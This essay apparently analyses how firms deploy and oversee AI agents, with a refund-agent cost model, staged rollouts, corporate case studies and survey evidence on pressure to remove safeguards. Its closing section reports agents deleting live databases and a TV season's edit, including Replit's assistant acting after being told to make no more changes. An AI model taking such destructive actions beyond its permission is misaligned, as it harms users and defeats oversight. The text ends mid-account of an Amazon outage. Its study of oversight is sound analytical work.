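The best recent usage data come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent for programmers. In manual mode, it asks for permission before it runs commands, and users approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command.

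An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe and an attentive user would approve them too. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they use their judgement when they have something substantial to judge. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

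Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a dangerous command could not damage anything of their own. People protecting their own work may be more careful, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would catch only 41%.

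Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Longer-term evidence comes from programmers who review code before a project accepts it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

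Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing justified trust, but they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, approving more of it and commenting less would be sensible. The change was also small. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which looked for signs of habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments, suggests that it may be too small to show up there. Reviewers were far from rubber-stamping the code, since they approved little more than a third of the time even in the later half.

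Experienced users may also be directing their attention differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which these users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks. Watching for problems could be a better use of time than approving every search, but only if the problems are visible, and a wrong refund looks the same as a correct one.

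### How checking can weaken the checker

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem goes beyond tiredness because "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent takes over the routine work, people get less practice and gradually lose the skill and the knowledge of current conditions that they need to spot an unusual mistake. The rare difficult case then reaches somebody who is out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation.

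The danger to the retailer would grow as staff change. Its current clerks have decided thousands of refunds themselves, but a clerk who joins next year may only ever approve the agent's decisions, and may learn the returns policy mainly from the agent's explanations, including the wrong ones.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not observed it. Developers often use people's ratings and approvals to improve a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make the next reviewer's job harder. The paper is an argument based on other people's research, and some of its evidence on lost skills comes from early studies or workers' own accounts.

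Their practical proposals are easier to test. A company can have reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's, rotate them between reviewing and doing the work, group related actions into one review, and enforce breaks. It can also plant known mistakes among the agent's decisions and count how many the reviewers catch.

The retailer's savings depend on the share of mistakes its clerks catch, which it could measure by planting mistakes for them to find. The planted mistakes should resemble the agent's real ones, including the awkward ones about policy, and ordinary software would have to intercept them so that no wrong refund went out. If clerks caught 80 out of 100, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so the retailer would need to plant more than 100 to be confident that the rate is above the 73% needed to break even.

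Clerks may resent being tested in secret, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes. The retailer could reduce this problem by telling clerks that planted mistakes exist and reporting results only for the whole team.

Planted mistakes might also keep people alert, although the evidence is thin. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure. When one faultless task came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that any extra alertness fades quickly.

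### Checking only the doubtful cases

If reviewing every case is expensive and tiring, a company can instead review only the cases most likely to be wrong. This works if the agent tends to be less confident in the decisions it gets wrong. Suppose clerks take over the 30% of requests the refund agent is least confident about, decide them from scratch at $16 each, and leave the rest unchecked.

| What the least confident 30% of requests contain | Cost of the agent and clerks' work | Loss from unchecked mistakes | Total per request |
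|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the agent's mistakes | $5.30 | $10.00 | $15.30 |
| 30% of its mistakes, as if chosen at random | $5.30 | $35.00 | $40.30 |

The retailer saves a little if the confidence signal is good, but if the signal is useless, it loses heavily while appearing to have a sensible safeguard. A useless signal is a realistic danger, because the most accurate model on Princeton's leaderboard was barely better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

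Ahuja measured how much checking such a signal could save. The study ran four models on six document tasks of the kind that regulated financial firms do every day, such as screening names against a list and reconciling accounts. For each setup, Ahuja used half of the cases to choose the confidence level below which a person should check the answer, aiming to leave no more than 1% of the output wrong. Ahuja then tested the rule on the other half.

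When models gave only an answer, people had to check all of their output. When the instructions also told the models to cite a source and state their confidence, people had to check 49%, and the remaining error stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 setups. Having the models review their own work as well reduced checking to 44% but took nearly twice as long. The error then stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 setups, but a difference of one setup is too small to show that self-review made the rule less dependable.

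The 100% figure follows from the method, which ranks answers only by stated confidence and so cannot rank them when a model states none. A company could use other clues, such as the amount at stake or whether the customer has two accounts. Ahuja did not test human reviewers, so the results measure how much people would have to check but not how many mistakes they would find. Most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones, and the models' confidence was almost useless on summaries of genuine filings.

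People therefore need to check a random sample of the cases the agent is confident about, as well as those it escalates, as in the insurance example. Otherwise, nobody would discover that the agent had become confidently wrong about a new policy.

### A lasting principle or a stopgap

Pan and colleagues suggest that human review may remain a deliberate part of the design even as agents improve. One reason, according to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, is that people often change their minds about what they want as they see the results. Even an accurate agent can't get such a task right the first time, because its user hasn't yet decided what they want. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent serves people whose needs conflict, so no amount of training will make every action acceptable to everyone.

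The opposite view is that review is a stopgap that cancels the savings. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic that approving every command becomes the bottleneck once coding sessions last for hours or run in parallel. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly notes that a company whose agents produce ten times as much code doesn't get ten times as many reviewers.

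In the refund example, review doesn't cancel the savings. Checking takes four minutes where deciding takes 12, so even with every request under review, most of the clerks' time becomes free. But the case for checking everything weakens as the agent improves. A check is worth its cost if the loss it prevents is larger than the price of the check:

catch rate × error rate × loss per mistake > cost of a check

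With a $2 check, an 80% catch rate and a $500 loss, this holds as long as the agent gets more than 0.5% of requests wrong. At the current 10%, each check prevents an average loss of $40. If a better model cut the error rate to 0.3%, each would prevent a loss of only $1.20, and the retailer would do better to stop reviewing ordinary refunds. Rare mistakes are probably also harder to notice, which would lower the catch rate, so checks would stop being worthwhile at an error rate somewhat above 0.5%.

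The same calculation favors checking when mistakes are severe. If a wrong action could cost $100,000, a $2 check is worthwhile even when only one such action in 40,000 is wrong. Consistent with this, Anthropic made the automated check the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

When work has a clear right answer, the need for people to approve every step or every ordinary decision looks temporary. Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed relied on such approval partly because they had no good tests. People will probably have to review actions with severe consequences, and work whose goals emerge along the way, for much longer.

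The retailer still has to sample some requests after it stops checking ordinary refunds, because the error rate that justified stopping can change with the next model or policy. Having clerks decide 300 random requests a month, without seeing the agent's answers, would cost about $22,000 a year, or 22 cents per request. Each month's sample would contain about one mistake by the agent at an error rate of 0.3%, and about nine at 3%. The clerks would also make about six mistakes of their own, so a manager would have to settle each disagreement before counting it as the agent's mistake.

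## Releasing in stages, and pulling back when it fails

Tests and human reviewers catch many problems before a system goes live, but the first weeks of real use usually reveal some that nobody expected. A company can limit the damage by giving the system a little work at first, adding more only while results stay good, and keeping a way to take the work back. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank made two of the best-known corporate retreats from AI, but both kept using their systems. They had counted savings or cut staff on too little evidence.

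### Running silently beside the staff

In a *shadow run*, the system decides every live request, but its decisions go only into a log. The retailer's clerks carry on as before. In four weeks the refund agent would decide about 7,700 requests, at a cost of $3,850.

The retailer can start by rechecking only the requests on which the clerk and the agent disagreed. If the clerks get 2% of requests wrong, the agent gets 3% wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 375. At 12 minutes each, a manager can settle those in 75 hours, while rechecking everything would take more than 1,500. This method misses any request that the clerk and the agent got wrong in the same way, perhaps because the written policy misled them both. The manager should therefore also recheck a random sample of the requests on which they agreed.

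A shadow run exposes the agent to the stale records, odd messages and busy periods that a pilot with cleaned data leaves out. But it can't show what happens after the agent makes a decision, such as a customer disputing a reply or a payment going out twice, because customers never see the replies and no money moves.

### A small share of live refunds

For the first live cases, the retailer should pick requests where a mistake is cheap. Suppose 60,000 of its 100,000 yearly requests are for $100 or less, on orders paid for with a single card, and that these refunds average $50. The retailer could hand them over like this, while clerks keep everything else:

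| Stage | What the agent decides alone | Decisions a week | Most it can pay in a day | What clerks recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, four weeks | Nothing | None | Nothing | Disagreements and a sample of the rest |
| First release, eight weeks | 10% of small refunds | 115 | $1,600 | Every decision, within a day |
| Second release, eight weeks | 50% of small refunds | 575 | $8,000 | 115 random decisions a week |
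| General release | 95% of small refunds | 1,100 | $16,000 | 300 random decisions a month |

The daily limit is about twice what the agent would pay on a normal day. The retailer should choose the customers at random so that the small refunds clerks still handle are a fair baseline. Keeping 5% of small refunds with clerks after the general release preserves that comparison and keeps the clerks in practice.

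The retailer also needs written conditions for moving to the next stage. For example, it might accept an error rate of up to 3% on small refunds and want to be 95% confident that the agent meets that limit. With about 920 decisions in the first release, the agent could then make at most 18 mistakes, a measured rate of just under 2%. An agent exactly as accurate as the clerks would make more than 18 mistakes nearly half the time. If the agent narrowly misses the target, the retailer should collect more decisions at the same stage before judging the agent. The retailer also needs to set a final date for the decision, or the limited release may drag on as the pilot did.

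### Monitoring and stop rules

The conditions for stopping have to work faster than the conditions for widening. The retailer could adopt four:

- If the agent refunds more than the customer paid, pays twice or pays the wrong person, it stops until somebody finds the cause.
- If clerks find eight or more mistakes in a week of the first release, the agent goes back to the shadow run.
- If the day's payments reach the limit, ordinary software blocks further payments and sends the remaining requests to clerks.
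- If customers whom the agent refused complain one and a half times as often over a month as those whom clerks refused, the manager reviews all its refusals.

The limit is eight mistakes a week, although 3% of 115 decisions is only three or four, because a lower limit would cause too many false alarms. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would make at least four mistakes in about one week out of five, so a limit of four would have an 83% chance of stopping it at some point during the eight weeks. A limit of eight would have only about a 2% chance of stopping it over the same period, and would still catch a jump to 10% in the first week about nine times out of ten. It would often miss a rise to 4%, but at that rate the agent would make about 37 mistakes in eight weeks and fail the condition for widening.

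The payment limit caps the loss from a rare but serious failure. An agent that repeated the same refunds all weekend could cost the retailer $100,000 without a limit, but no more than $3,200 under the limit for the first release. Staff have to raise the limit before the Christmas returns arrive, or it will shut the agent down on the busiest day of the year.

### A way back that somebody has tried

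The retailer can turn the agent off with one setting, but somebody then has to do its work. In general release, the agent does the work of about seven of the 12 clerks. If those seven have left, the other five are already busy with the remaining requests, so the queue grows by more than 1,000 a week.

The safest course is to keep enough clerks, or a contract for temporary ones, until the agent has been through a Christmas rush. Keeping all seven clerks for an extra six months costs $175,000, at $50,000 a year each, so managers will be tempted to let them go sooner.

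The retailer can also restore an earlier version of the agent, but the supplier may have retired the old model. Staff also need a list of every decision the agent made after the fault began, so that they can pay the customers it wrongly refused. The retailer can test all this by turning the agent off on an ordinary working day and timing how long it takes for every open request to reach a clerk.

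### Klarna's partial return to people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, released a customer-service assistant built with OpenAI in early 2024. After one month, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant was available in 23 markets, had handled 2.3 million conversations, or two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries, and finished in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a podcast from one of Klarna's investors, praised the team for shipping it "in record time".

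If 700 people each work 160 hours a month, they have just under three minutes for each of those 2.3 million conversations. The figure is plausible if many of the questions were simple, or if staff handled several chats at once.

An outsider's test suggests that many were indeed simple. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant in 2024, according to *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). The assistant made nothing up, but it repeated the help pages and quickly passed him on to a person. He described it as basically a filter in front of customer support.

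Klarna also started from a low baseline. In *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, the journalist March (2025) reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted the company had not been especially good at automated phone menus and FAQ pages. Better help pages might therefore have produced some of the same gain for much less money. Measuring that would have required comparing the assistant with improved self-service alone.

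In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Ivanova found that Klarna's new recruits so far were two freelancers in a pilot and that the company was still not replacing most employees who left, although news reports described it as abandoning AI and hiring people again. People had also never stopped answering customers. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions a few thousand human agents whom Klarna employed through outside firms at the time. March reports that the assistant's workload had meanwhile grown from the equivalent of 700 full-time staff to 800.

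The assistant kept growing, and by November 2025 it was doing the work of 853 people and had saved Klarna about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). In early 2026, the trade publication CX Dive reported that Klarna was leaving easy questions to the assistant and recruiting some of its customers to provide human help as a "VIP experience". Siemiatkowski still planned to reduce headcount and outsourcing in the long run.

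Klarna has been more cautious with its next product, a personal assistant that shops, makes bookings and manages returns. The company opened a waitlist in November, as Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) announced, and EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group of* (2026) reports that only a small group of early users has access.

In 2024, Klarna neglected the step of choosing a measure of success. It had a satisfaction score but, by Siemiatkowski's account, gave too much weight to cost. His account deserves as much caution as the original boast, because he gave no figure for the lower quality and made the admission while Klarna was promising customers that they could always reach a person. Klarna's emphasis was different in its results for the end of 2025, which told investors that it had cut headcount by 49% since 2022 while revenue doubled, "proving"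 that the right technology lets a company do more with less.

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, began using a voice bot on its customer-service line in June 2025, according to the Finance Sector Union. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* explains that the bot asked callers what they needed and passed them to a suitable specialist. In July, the bank announced that it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles. It cited a fall of about 2,000 calls a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

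Staff saw the opposite. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes call volumes rising and the bank offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The 45 employees could stay, move to another role or leave with a payment.

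Even if the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, that would have been weak evidence for cutting 45 jobs. At 38 hours a week, 45 people work 1,710 hours, so each avoided call would have had to take about 51 minutes to account for their time. The bot may also have shortened the remaining calls, and staff do more than answer phones, but those effects would have to be large to make up the difference.

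A saving of that size is also hard to detect. The bank's contact centre handles about 50,000 calls a day, according to *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* (Tarre, 2026). If volume was similar in 2025, 2,000 calls were less than 1% of the total for a five-day week, and a change in interest rates could easily have changed the number of calls by more than that.

The bank had not measured a baseline. It announced the cuts about a month after the bot went live, too soon to separate the bot's effect from ordinary changes in demand. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’* (2025) concluded just as hastily from a rise in calls that "the opposite happened". Calls might have risen even more without the bot. The bank could have measured the bot's effect by sending a random tenth of callers straight to staff for a few months and comparing how much staff time each group needed.

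The bank also nearly lost the staff it needed to pull back. If the 45 people had left before the union objected, it would have had to recruit and train others while the calls kept coming.

Both sides told the story to their advantage. The bank's statement does not mention calls, while the union's article ends with an invitation to join. The reversal was also narrow. By September 2026, the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts at the bank that year, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said that over 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles. It attributed the changes to customer needs and ways of working as well as technology, so it is unclear how many of the cuts were due to AI.

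### Deployments that lasted and grew

The same bank has one of the better-documented deployments that grew. In November 2024 it launched a generative AI chatbot on a platform it had developed with Microsoft. The chatbot now handles over two million conversations a month by voice and text. The system limits what AI may do by type of case. It answers simple questions itself, follows a fixed procedure for regulated matters such as fraud disputes, and passes customers who seem vulnerable to a person, along with the conversation so far. The bank and Microsoft agreed on readiness criteria, safeguards and automatic escalation, though Microsoft doesn't publish the thresholds.

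In May 2026, 84.6% of the self-service text conversations ended without leaving the messaging channel. In August, Commonwealth Bank (2026) told investors that the figure was 86%. If this includes customers who gave up or telephoned the next day, it overstates the chatbot's success. The share who contact the bank again within a week would be more informative. The bank also told investors that it had led its rivals in customer recommendations for 44 months, so its lead began before the chatbot was introduced and continued afterwards. This is only mildly reassuring, because the score covers everything the bank does.

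The bank also released a financial assistant, Companion, in stages. It first tested Companion with 10,000 business customers, according to East & Partners, and later extended it to 100,000, according to Broker Daily's *Business lending surges as CBA steps up AI*. Commonwealth Bank's *Reimagining banking with CommBank Companion* (2026) sets limits much like those in the refund plan. The assistant may not advise on regulated products or make decisions for customers, and people are available to help. The bank has begun a controlled pilot of business loans handled from end to end, where a wrong decision would cost far more.

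Growth doesn't mean that a system has paid for itself. Commonwealth Bank expects the gross benefits of its AI work to exceed its investment in the year to June 2027, which implies that they hadn't yet. Companies can also credit a new system with gains that came before it. Commonwealth Bank's *How CommBank uses AI to protect customers & power innovation* attributes a fall of about 20% in customers' losses in late 2025 to AI that detects scams and fraud. The bank's agent that writes new fraud-detection rules couldn't have contributed, because it arrived in April 2026 (*CommBank develops AI agent that spots new fraud and helps build defences*, 2026).

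The German bank Commerzbank has a smaller deployment. Microsoft's *Commerzbank AG fuels 30,000 monthly conversations with Foundry Agent Service* reports that the bank's agent, Ava, resolves about 75% of more than 30,000 conversations a month without staff. Ava already handles balance inquiries and some credit card matters, and Commerzbank plans to extend it to lending. Microsoft sells the software behind Ava, so it has a reason to feature its best customers. It also says that agents at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO support 3.5 million conversations a year, but that figure doesn't show how many ended well.

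In a newer case, the cosmetics company L'Oréal keeps people in charge of each customer conversation. Its advisers used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes to issue a discount code. Now they type a request and AI tools carry it out, and the time it takes to handle a case has fallen by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). However, the 15-screen process was badly designed, and a single button for discount codes might have saved much of the same time.

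### McDonald's, and what famous cases leave out

McDonald's spent three years testing an automated drive-through ordering system from IBM, and ended the trial in 2024. Ivanova recalls that the system tried to add bacon to ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets. It was never generally released, so this was a stopped pilot rather than a failed deployment, and stopping may have been sensible. The step McDonald's most likely skipped was setting an error threshold, because a chain that had settled on an acceptable error rate could probably have decided in less than three years. But McDonald's may have had a threshold that the system kept narrowly missing. The trial began before ChatGPT existed, so it is a poor guide to current systems.

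Funny mistakes are poor evidence of how often a system fails. If a restaurant's system took a million orders and got 1% wrong, customers would have 10,000 mistakes to film, and the restaurant's staff might have made more. Stories also become exaggerated as people repeat them. Information Age listed Klarna among companies that had replaced customer-service staff with chatbots and rehired some of them, though Klarna had kept its outsourced staff throughout and had hired two freelancers by the time the story was first reported.

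The well-known cases can't show how common reversals are. Journalists cover famous brands, suppliers publish their successes, and a firm that turns off a chatbot has no reason to announce it. The 45 jobs became news because a union could take the bank to a tribunal and had members who saw the call queues. At a company without a union, the same mistake might appear only as longer waiting times.

They also cannot establish that skipping a step causes a reversal, because nobody has counted how many successful deployments skipped that step. Klarna had a weak baseline and focused too much on cost, and its assistant was in 23 markets within a month of its global release, but the assistant was doing more work nearly two years later.

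## Whether pressure to deploy leads firms to remove safeguards

Klarna's focus on cost and Commonwealth Bank's hasty job cuts fit a wider worry that companies under pressure to show returns from AI will drop the tests and human checks that keep it safe. There is good evidence that executives feel this pressure, and some evidence that it leads companies to loosen security controls. Nobody seems to have compared accident rates at companies under more and less pressure, so it is unknown whether the pressure leads to more accidents.

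### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Boards and competitors press managers to show returns from AI soon.
2. Human review and testing use up much of what AI saves.
3. Managers can cut review and testing faster than engineers can make a system reliable.
4. Managers will therefore cut them, and AI systems will gain autonomy before they are reliable enough to have it.

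The refund agent shows how tempting it can be to remove safeguards. Suppose the agent charges 50 cents per request and gets 10% of requests wrong, and each mistake costs $500. Clerks check every decision for $2 and catch 80% of the mistakes. Handling 100,000 requests a year then costs the retailer $250,000, excluding the cost of mistakes, and $200,000 of that pays for checks. If the finance director demands lower costs by the end of the quarter, the head of customer service can cut this bill by 80% in an afternoon by turning the checks off. That would be sensible only if engineers first reduced the error rate from 10% to 0.5%.

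Without the checks, 10,000 wrong decisions a year would reach customers instead of 2,000, and the losses would rise from $1 million to $5 million. Even after saving the cost of the checks, the retailer would be $3.8 million worse off. But the saving would appear in the customer service budget at once, while the losses would build up over months through complaints, disputed payments and lost customers. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's costs therefore has a reason to turn the checks off.

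Pressure to deploy doesn't necessarily lead firms to remove safeguards. A manager who approves an agent expects to be blamed if it goes wrong, and may fear that more than they want to save money.

### Pressure from boards and competitors

Most chief executives report pressure to show results from AI. For Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026), the Harris Poll surveyed 900 chief executives in February and March, all at companies with revenue above $500 million. In the United States, 72% said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% a year earlier. Dataiku gives the worldwide figure as 62% in one place and 67% in another. Four in five chief executives worldwide thought their job was at risk in 2026 if AI failed.

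WRITER (2026) surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 other employees around the turn of the year and found that 64% of chief executives feared losing their job if they failed to lead their company through the change to AI. Dataiku and WRITER both sell software for building and managing agents, and chief executives with this fear are likely customers, so the companies' agreement is weaker support than it looks. Chief information officers also face pressure. In another Harris Poll survey, Dataiku (2026) found that 85% of them expected their pay to depend on measurable results from AI.

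Pressure for returns differs from pressure to deploy, because a board that wants returns may also tell managers to close weak pilots, which is a safe way to save money. In the survey of chief executives, 65% worried more about investing too much in AI, and 35% worried more about investing too little.

Three-quarters of the executives in WRITER's survey said their company's AI strategy was "more for show" than for guidance. This is a bad sign for planning, but it explains stalled pilots better than it explains reckless releases, because a company that only wants to look busy can announce pilots without giving an agent any power.

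Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Of the 3,700 business and IT decision makers surveyed, 67% had felt pressured to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described the concerns as "extreme" and said they were overridden to keep up with competitors and demand within the company. It is unclear whether that means one in seven of all respondents (14%) or of those who felt pressured (10%). Either way, these respondents described pressure to ignore a risk, not just pressure to make money. However, Trend Micro sells security software, and respondents who had felt pressured only once could still answer yes.

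### How much of the saving goes on checks

Whether pressure to deploy would lead a firm to remove checks on the refund agent depends on how long each check takes. A four-minute check uses up 36% of the $5.50 that the agent saves on each request, before counting mistakes. A ten-minute check uses up 91%, and a finance director could reasonably question whether the agent is worth using.

Some companies have been surprised by how much work it takes to supervise AI. A former vice president of a telecommunications company told Deloitte's interviewers, "We thought we were going to automate jobs." The former executive instead expected agents to add to staff's work at first, because people would have to watch them, check their measurements and step in when an agent needed approval. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the burden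 of checking, was the most common concern about AI.

Testing can also be expensive. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that thorough tests of agents that take many steps cost far more than tests of systems that give a single answer, and that most companies can't afford them. This applies more to an agent that can do almost anything on a computer than to one that decides refunds. The retailer's repeated test cost only $4,400 in agent fees and clerks' time, not counting preparation, because the task is narrow and has a written policy.

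The premise therefore holds for many projects but not all. It is weakest where checks are quick or ordinary software can do them, and managers there have little to gain from removing the checks.

### Whether managers loosen controls

A company can turn off a check in minutes, but reliability improves much more slowly, as the Princeton tests showed. A company with one narrow task may improve it faster by fixing the faults its tests reveal or switching to a better model, but even that takes weeks. The third premise is close to self-evident, but it only shows what managers could do.

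Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* is the best available evidence of what firms do under pressure to deploy AI. It surveyed 2,001 IT decision makers in seven countries whose companies use or pilot AI. Ninety percent reported pressure on security teams to loosen access controls so that AI-driven automation would work, though only about one in five called the pressure strong.

The survey also asked what happens when security requirements conflict with speed:

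- Fewer than a third said their company consistently enforces the requirements.
- About a quarter said it grants exceptions case by case.
- About another quarter said it turns controls off temporarily or grants *standing access*, which is permission that stays in place all the time rather than for one task.
- About 11% said staff get around the controls with unapproved tools.

Many of these companies knew the risk they were accepting. Seventy-three percent of respondents agreed that standing access for agents and other automated accounts increases risk, and 68% said security teams often accept it under operational pressure. Gerald Auger, a security specialist whom Delinea interviewed, says controls turned off "temporarily" never come back on.

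Delinea's findings come close to showing that pressure removes safeguards, but they have limits. Delinea sells access controls, so it profits if companies believe theirs are too loose. Its question about pressure did not separate AI agents from other automation. Delinea's own interviewees point out that exceptions to access rules are much older than AI, and companies made the same compromises when they moved to cloud computing. Access controls are also only one kind of safeguard, and a company that loosens them may still have a clerk approve every refund. Delinea also reports that many organisations have not yet had a security incident linked to weak control of AI accounts.

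### Autonomy that a system has earned

A company that stops checking an agent's work may be reckless or sensible, and the two can look identical from outside. The difference lies in the error rate and the cost of a mistake. The table below shows this for the refund agent, with the same $2 checks and 80% catch rate:

| Agent's error rate | Cost of a mistake | Loss that each check prevents | Yearly effect of ending checks |
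|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $40.00 | $3.8 million loss |
| 3% | $500 | $12.00 | $1 million loss |
| 3% | $50 | $1.20 | $80,000 gain |
| 0.3% | $500 | $1.20 | $80,000 gain |

In the last two rows, giving the agent autonomy is justified because the checks cost more than the losses they prevent. Removing checks is unsafe if they prevent more loss than they cost, or if the company doesn't know which row describes its situation. A retailer that removes them on a guess is reckless even if the guess is right. Even when removing the checks is justified, the company also needs to limit how much a single mistake can lose, as the retailer does with its daily limit on payments.

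Deloitte's headline is that agents are "scaling faster than the guardrails". In its survey from August and September 2025, 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% said they had a mature model for governing them. The 74% is a forecast for 2027, so it can't be compared directly with the 21%, which describes 2025. At the time of the survey, only 23% were using agents at least moderately, about the same as the share that reported mature governance.

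The published figures don't show whether the companies using agents at least moderately were the ones without a mature governance model. If governance had nothing to do with use, about four-fifths of these users would have gone ahead without a mature model. If the heaviest users had built governance first, nearly all of them would have had one. Governance may also improve before 2027, since the share of companies calling themselves highly prepared on risk and governance had risen by six percentage points in a year, to 30%.

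Deloitte's interviews are more worrying than its percentages, because some leaders discovered that their company had put AI models into production without formal oversight or monitoring. One found that nobody had a clear list of the AI tools and models in use. Deloitte puts this down to teams developing systems without central tracking. These safeguards had never existed, so the companies had not removed them under pressure to deploy.

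EY (2026) surveyed senior AI executives and concluded in September that companies' processes and controls are not keeping pace with autonomous systems. EY, like Deloitte, sells advice on governance. Neither firm's survey measured whether the agents were reliable enough for their work, so neither can show how much of the autonomy was unsafe.

### Employees who don't wait for approval

Safeguards can also fail without any manager deciding to remove them. Challapally and colleagues found that workers at over 90% of the companies they surveyed regularly used personal AI tools at work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription. At least half of the companies therefore had staff using personal AI tools but no official subscription. Many of these workers used the tools several times a day while their employer's official projects were stuck in the pilot phase.

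The 90% is the share of companies where at least some staff use the tools, not the share of workers who use them. Most of this use also gives the tools little autonomy. A lawyer who drafts a contract in a personal ChatGPT account still reads the draft before sending it. The main danger is that confidential information leaves the company. In WRITER's survey, 67% of executives believed that an unapproved tool had already caused a data leak or security breach at their company, but their belief is weaker evidence than a count of actual breaches.

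Unapproved agents are riskier because they can act. Delinea describes the spread of OpenClaw, a free agent that can change files and run commands on its user's computer without asking. According to the security firm Censys, the number of copies reachable over the internet rose from 1,000 to 21,000 in one week in January 2026. Trend Micro found that employees at one in five organisations had installed it without IT approval. Employees usually give such an agent the same access they have, so the company's systems can't easily distinguish its actions from theirs.

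This suggests a different argument from the one about boards. If a company protects itself by leaving an official pilot unreleased, some of the work may move to tools with no tests, logs or limits. In that case, strict gates would increase unsafe use, and releasing a modest, supervised tool sooner would make the company safer. The evidence is only suggestive, because Challapally and colleagues did not compare companies with and without stalled pilots. Staff might use personal tools just as much where the official ones work well.

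### Incidents in which agents caused damage

An incident fully supports the argument only if pressure to deploy led a company to remove a safeguard that would have prevented the damage. In the best-known incidents, the evidence of a missing safeguard is much clearer than the evidence of pressure.

In July 2025 an AI coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to make no more changes. Lemkin was building an application as a public experiment, and no board was demanding results from it. The assistant was able to change live data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. Lemkin later recovered the data, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

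*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes a similar accident at PocketOS in April, when the coding agent Cursor deleted the company's database in nine seconds. Nobody can step in that fast, so a safeguard has to work before the agent acts, by withholding permission to delete or by requiring approval first.

In October, an AI agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition, according to *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026). *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) adds that the agent had access to the production server and wiped out months of work. A release date a few weeks away could well have made people hurry, but that is a guess. A separate backup, which television producers needed long before they used agents, would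 have prevented most of the harm.

### Amazon's outages

The incident with the clearest signs of pressure was an outage at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in one part of mainland China. The Decoder, citing four people who spoke to the Financial Times, reports that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

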